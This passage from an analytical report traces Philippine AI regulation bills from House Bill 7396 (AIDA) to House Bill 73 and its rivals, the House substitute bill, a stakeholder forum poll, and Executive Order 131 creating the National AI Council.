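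The bill was also not a government priority. LEDAC, the council in which the president and congressional leaders agree on legislation, had no AI regulation bill on its list for the 19th Congress as of 29 May 2025 (LEDAC, 2025). The list did include bills on digital government and internet access. It also included several new public bodies, such as a Department of Water Resources and a virology institute, so AIDA's absence does not reflect a general refusal to create agencies. Bills can pass without being on the list, but they have lower priority in Congress.

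The executive branch was still working out its own position. In March 2025, the National Innovation Council approved an expert group to study AI and inform future policy (NEDA, 2025). This gave the government some reason to wait for the group's findings, although no official is on record as asking the House to do so.

The rest of the explanation is inference. The eight months before the working group's first meeting were probably the most damaging delay, since they used up more than half of the time between the hearing and the end of the Congress. Legislators kept filing new bills during that period, each with its own proposal for who should be in charge. The House then had other business, including the May 2025 elections and five joint hearings on fake news and disinformation between February and early June.

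An earlier start might not have been enough. A merged bill would still have had to pass the House before going to the Senate, where it had no obvious counterpart. For the Senate, the Inter-Parliamentary Union lists only Estrada's training bill and a resolution on AI and jobs.

Barbers left the House when the Congress ended. Inquirer's *Barbers pushes for AI-regulating gov’t agency* (2025) reports that he urged his colleagues in the 20th Congress to revive the bill. He still wanted a "watchdog", but the threats he named had changed since 2023 and were now foreign propagandists, lobbyists, bandits and terrorist groups.

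## What has happened to the proposal since 2025?

House Bill 7396 came back in the 20th Congress as House Bill 73, one of about 40 House bills on AI. A House working group has since taken up a substitute bill, but the House does not appear to have voted on it by early December 2026. In November, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. set up a coordinating council by executive order. The council took on part of the job Barbers had wanted AIDA to do, but it cannot license or penalise developers.

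### House Bill 73 and its main rivals

Rep. Bernadette Barbers, who represents the Surigao del Norte district formerly represented by Robert Ace Barbers, refiled the proposal as House Bill 73 on 30 June 2025. It has been pending in the House of Representatives since 29 July. The new bill has the same faults as the original, including the two board seats for offices that no longer exist.

Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026) reported about 40 AI bills in the House and seven in the Senate. The Inter-Parliamentary Union had counted nine in the House in the previous Congress, though the two counts may not cover the same range of subjects.

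Two of the new bills are complete alternatives to AIDA. Martin Romualdez, Speaker in the previous Congress, and two other members filed House Bill 13, *An Act Establishing a Regulatory Framework* (2025). Rep. Raymond Adrian Salceda filed House Bill 57, *An Act Instituting the National Artificial Intelligence Code of the Philippines* (2025).

| | House Bill 73 (Barbers) | House Bill 13 (Romualdez) | House Bill 57 (Salceda) |
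|---|---|---|---|
| New body | AIDA | An advisory council, a regulatory board and a research centre | Bureau of Artificial Intelligence Systems |
| Answers to | Office of the President | DICT for the council and the centre; the DICT secretary chairs the board | DICT |
| Treatment of risk | No tiers and no bans | No tiers, but bans some uses | A high-risk class with extra duties, and bans on some uses |
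| Tools for investigation | None specified | Subpoenas, inspections and auditors | Subpoenas, inspections and audits |
| Penalties | Those in existing laws | Six months to six years in prison for banned uses | Up to 5 million pesos for unregistered high-risk systems; up to six years in prison, 10 million pesos or both for the worst offences |

House Bill 13 would give its regulator the investigative powers that AIDA lacks. The board could open an investigation on its own initiative, inspect a company's premises and appoint "automation auditors" to examine how an algorithm behaves. But the board's six members would have to act unanimously, so any one of them, such as the trade secretary or the intelligence agency, could block any case. Inspectors could not look at trade secrets or proprietary information. A company would probably argue that this exemption covers its model and training data,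 which an auditor would most need to see.

The bill also contains an AI bill of rights. It covers protection from unsafe systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, the right to know when an AI system is in use, and the right to a remedy, including a human alternative where appropriate. Much of the wording comes from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022 as non-binding guidance.

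House Bill 13 would make this guidance law without adding much enforcement. Its prison terms apply only to the banned uses. The board could fine a company for violating one of the rights, but the bill sets no amounts. The ban on "social scoring" is also oddly narrow, because the bill defines it as rating a person's influence from their followers, friends and posts on social networks. It might not cover a government programme that ranked citizens by their debts or police records.

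House Bill 57 is the most detailed of the three. Under Salceda's bill, the bank with the credit-scoring model would have to tell applicants that it used AI, keep audits for bias, and let people appeal a refusal to a human. The bureau would probably class the model as high-risk, since finance is one of the bill's critical sectors. The bank would then have to register the model and submit it for review before launch, or risk a fine of up to 5 million pesos per violation. The statute itself would give the applicant from the poor province a right to human review, whereas under House Bill 73 any such right would depend on AIDA's rules.

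The bureau would have a lot of power and little independence. The DICT secretary would appoint its director and control its work directly. The bureau's interpretation of the law would bind government offices and private companies unless the Supreme Court reversed it, which seems to leave no role for the lower courts.

Salceda's explanatory note, unlike Barbers's, also gives economic figures. It cites a 2021 study by the consultancy Kearney and the Singaporean investor EDBI for the estimate that AI could contribute up to $92 billion to the Philippine economy by 2030. That is an argument for using AI, and it would support any of the three bills equally well.

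### The other bills of the 20th Congress

The Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence, which Rep. Keith Micah Tan first proposed in 2023, now has far more sponsors than AIDA. MEXC's *What is the proposed Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) lists five House bills that would create the council: 13, 1920, 3195, 5158 and 6920.

The idea of an AI bill of rights has also spread. *From principles to practice* (Ferrer and Tupaz, 2026) reports that House Bills 2827 and 3195 each list five fundamental rights. House Bill 13 also has five, and House Bill 57 has eight. Salceda's additions include a "right to non-obsolescence", which would entitle workers displaced by AI to retraining and employment protections.

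In the Senate, Jinggoy Estrada moved from his earlier training programme to a full regulatory bill, Senate Bill 852, filed in August 2025. Menon's *Regulating Risk* cites it under the same long title as House Bill 13 and describes a council that would write rules against harmful uses and enforce an AI bill of rights. The bill was pending in the Senate committee on sustainable development, innovation and futures thinking. Senator Pia Cayetano has a separate bill, Senate Bill 25. The House proposals therefore have possible counterparts in the Senate, unlike the AI bills of the 19th Congress.

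Rep. Ma. Nina Francesca Lacson has also become the second sponsor of Salceda's model with House Bill 7627, introduced in February 2026, which has the same title and would create the same bureau. Besides House Bill 73, the name AIDA is still used in the bill Morrison Foerster describes, which has risk tiers and bans, although it is not clear which numbered bill this is. That bill would keep Barbers's agency and correct one of the main omissions in his text.

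Several narrower bills cover the crimes Barbers warned about, and none depends on a new AI agency. As Menon explains, House Bill 3905 by Rep. Ziaur-Rahman Alonto Adiong would increase the penalty for a crime by one degree if the offender used AI. It would also make companies liable if they knowingly or negligently let others use their systems for crime. Senator Bam Aquino's Senate Bill 758 would give online platforms 24 hours to remove harmful deepfakes after a verified complaint. Senator Robinhood Padilla's Senate Bill 1714 would go further. It would add protection against commercial exploitation, fraud and threats to democratic processes, and set higher maximum fines for deepfakes made without consent.

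### Highly capable and general AI

Of the three bills in the table, only House Bill 57 deals directly with general-purpose AI. It defines a "foundation model" as a large-scale model "trained on broad data sets" and adaptable to many tasks, a definition that covers the systems behind today's chatbots. It would also set up an AI Safety Research Fund, financed from the annual budget, to pay for independent safety evaluations, attempts to find dangerous flaws in AI systems, and research on "long-term risks and safeguards".

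The bureau could suspend or prohibit any system that posed a significant threat to safety, rights or national security. Salceda's explanatory note goes further and mentions "moratoriums on emerging threats". These powers could apply to a highly capable model, but capability is not among the bill's criteria for high-risk systems, which are effect on rights, sector, degree of autonomy, use of profiling or surveillance, and scale of deployment. A model would not count as high-risk solely because it gave expert help with cyberattacks.

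The bill also gives the government limited leverage over the foreign companies that build the strongest models. If a provider discloses too little, the bill would allow the government to exclude it from certain public contracts and from supervised trials. A large foreign developer with few Philippine government customers could easily accept being excluded.

House Bill 13 bans lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without human intervention, but has no separate rules for general-purpose models. House Bill 73 does not mention such models, although AIDA could have covered them in its own rules.

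### The substitute bill

The House ICT committee again has a working group to produce a single text. Rep. Javier Miguel Lopez Benitez chaired its second meeting on 13 July 2026, according to *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* (2026) from UP-CIDS, a policy research centre at the University of the Philippines. Two UP-CIDS staff attended to present a brief on the draft.

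The substitute bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act. House Bill 13 has the same short title, and House Bill 73 only adds "of the Philippines", so whose proposal the working group preferred cannot be inferred from the name.

According to UP-CIDS's summary, the draft requires registration of AI systems but not of the companies behind them, whereas AIDA would have registered developers and deployers. A regulator could use a register of systems to see which models a bank used and for what, while a register of companies would show whom to contact but might not show that the bank had replaced its credit model. The draft also does not specify whether national law would override AI ordinances passed by cities and provinces, so a company could face different rules in different places.

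The work is further ahead than in the last Congress, when the working group started only in the final months. A substitute text existed by May 2026, and almost two years of the 20th Congress remained at the time of the July meeting. Around 60 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part in that meeting, according to *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026), published by Philstar. Momentum is less evident in the following months, with no sign of a committee report or a floor vote between August and early December.

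### The forum poll

UP-CIDS based the brief it gave the working group on a forum it held on 26 May 2026. The 120 online and 18 on-site participants came from government agencies, industry, universities and civil society, and answered 14 live poll questions about the substitute bill.

51% of respondents wanted the new body to be a commission. They were more divided on where to attach it, with 39% choosing DICT, 35% DOST and 17% the Office of the President, where Barbers had proposed to put AIDA.

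There was more agreement on what the law should contain:

- 82% wanted a framework law, with general principles in the statute and detailed rules left to agencies;
- 86% wanted the law to define the minimum content of a right to an explanation;
- 78% supported graduated penalties, and 92% supported imprisonment as a penalty;
- 64% wanted the law to combine its own funding with money from the annual budget;
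- 57% wanted both companies and individual systems to register, unlike the draft.

The first of these results supports Barbers's decision to file a short bill. The others mostly concern things his bill left out.

These figures describe the forum's participants, not the Philippine public or even the AI industry. Participants chose to attend, and UP-CIDS does not report how many answered each question. If all 138 did, the gap between DICT and DOST was only five or six people. UP-CIDS also classifies two narrow majorities differently, listing the 52% support for four risk tiers as a point of convergence but the 51% support for a commission as a point of divergence. The poll is mainly useful as a list of what the working group still had to settle.

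### Ferrer's objection

Ferrer argued that the Philippines lacks the AI economy Congress wants to regulate, and pointed to the outsourcing industry, which runs call centres and back offices for foreign companies. The industry had 1.57 million workers in 2023 and contributed 7.4% of the country's economic output. Ferrer sees AI as a direct threat to these workers' jobs as it takes over routine tasks. Licensing AI developers in Manila would not help a call-centre agent whose foreign client had switched to an AI system.

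According to Philstar's report on the July meeting, the draft has more provisions for building AI than for restricting it. The draft would fund access to computing power for Filipino researchers and encourage small businesses and schools to adopt AI.

That answers the criticism that the bill is only about control, but the number of provisions is a poor measure of a law's effect. One licensing clause can cost a small company more than it gains from ten promotional clauses. Computing power for researchers would also do little for the outsourcing workers.

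A country that imports most of its AI still has reasons to regulate how people use it. A bank can use a model to refuse a loan unfairly, whether the model was trained in California or locally. Ferrer does not seem to reject all AI legislation, since two months later he and Edsel Tupaz wrote about how to make an AI bill of rights work in a "downstream" Philippines. The practical disagreement is therefore about who should have the legal duties. Ferrer's objection is strong against a bill like House Bill 73, which would require every developer to register, and weaker against the credit-scoring rules in House Bill 57, which apply to financial institutions that use AI.

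### Executive Order 131

Marcos signed Executive Order 131 on 12 November 2026 without waiting for Congress. The order adopted a national AI governance framework and created the National Artificial Intelligence Council (NAIC). The Department of Economy, Planning and Development (DEPDev), the successor to the planning agency NEDA, had prepared the framework. Earlier in the year, DEPDev undersecretary Rosemarie Edillon had said that the framework would be ready in two months and that the department had already consulted stakeholders, according to Inquirer's *Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout* (2026).

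Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026) reports that the framework covers ethics and principles, standards and assurance, a risk-based policy toolkit, and the resources needed for AI development. TechPinas' *Philippines Establishes National AI Governance Framework* (2026) lists its six principles: AI should be explainable and open to scrutiny, safe and secure, run with accountability and integrity, centred on people, fair, and consistent with sustainable development. House Bill 73 had left out such a list. The framework builds on a national AI strategy approved in May 2025, and Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026) says it is in line with the regional guide that ASEAN adopted in 2024.

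The NAIC reports directly to the president. The Executive Secretary, who heads the Office of the President, is its chair, and the DEPDev secretary is vice-chair. According to TechPinas, the other members come from the agencies responsible for technology, science, education, labour, trade, finance and workforce training, and the president appoints one private-sector representative. This membership fits the economic aims of House Bill 7396 better than AIDA's board did. Trade and labour have seats, which they lacked on AIDA's board, and TechPinas's outline does not mention the military, the police or the intelligence agency.

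The council's task is "coordinating, facilitating, and monitoring" the framework and related government programmes. Palace Press Officer Claire Castro said that the president wanted a single direction for AI (Docot, 2026, *Castro*). She added that the order aimed to make AI responsible, safe and ethical, with enough safeguards to keep public trust. The NAIC is a direct response to the scattered policymaking that Barbers complained about in 2024, and creating it did not require a new law.

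The NAIC is not the "watchdog" that he also wanted. AIDA's regulatory powers would have come from a statute. An executive order only directs government agencies, and cannot create crimes or give a council powers over private companies that no statute provides. The NAIC could ask member agencies to apply the same fairness principles in their own fields, using whatever powers they already had. It could not itself order the bank to register its credit model or fine the bank for refusing.

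The government now has something close to two of the three bodies in House Bill 13. Under the order, the NAIC coordinates policy, and a National AI Center for Research and Innovation launched earlier, in February 2026, according to MEXC. The third body, the regulatory board, needs an act of Congress. A statute would also last longer than an executive order, which any later president can revoke. Marcos's term and the 20th Congress both end in June 2028.
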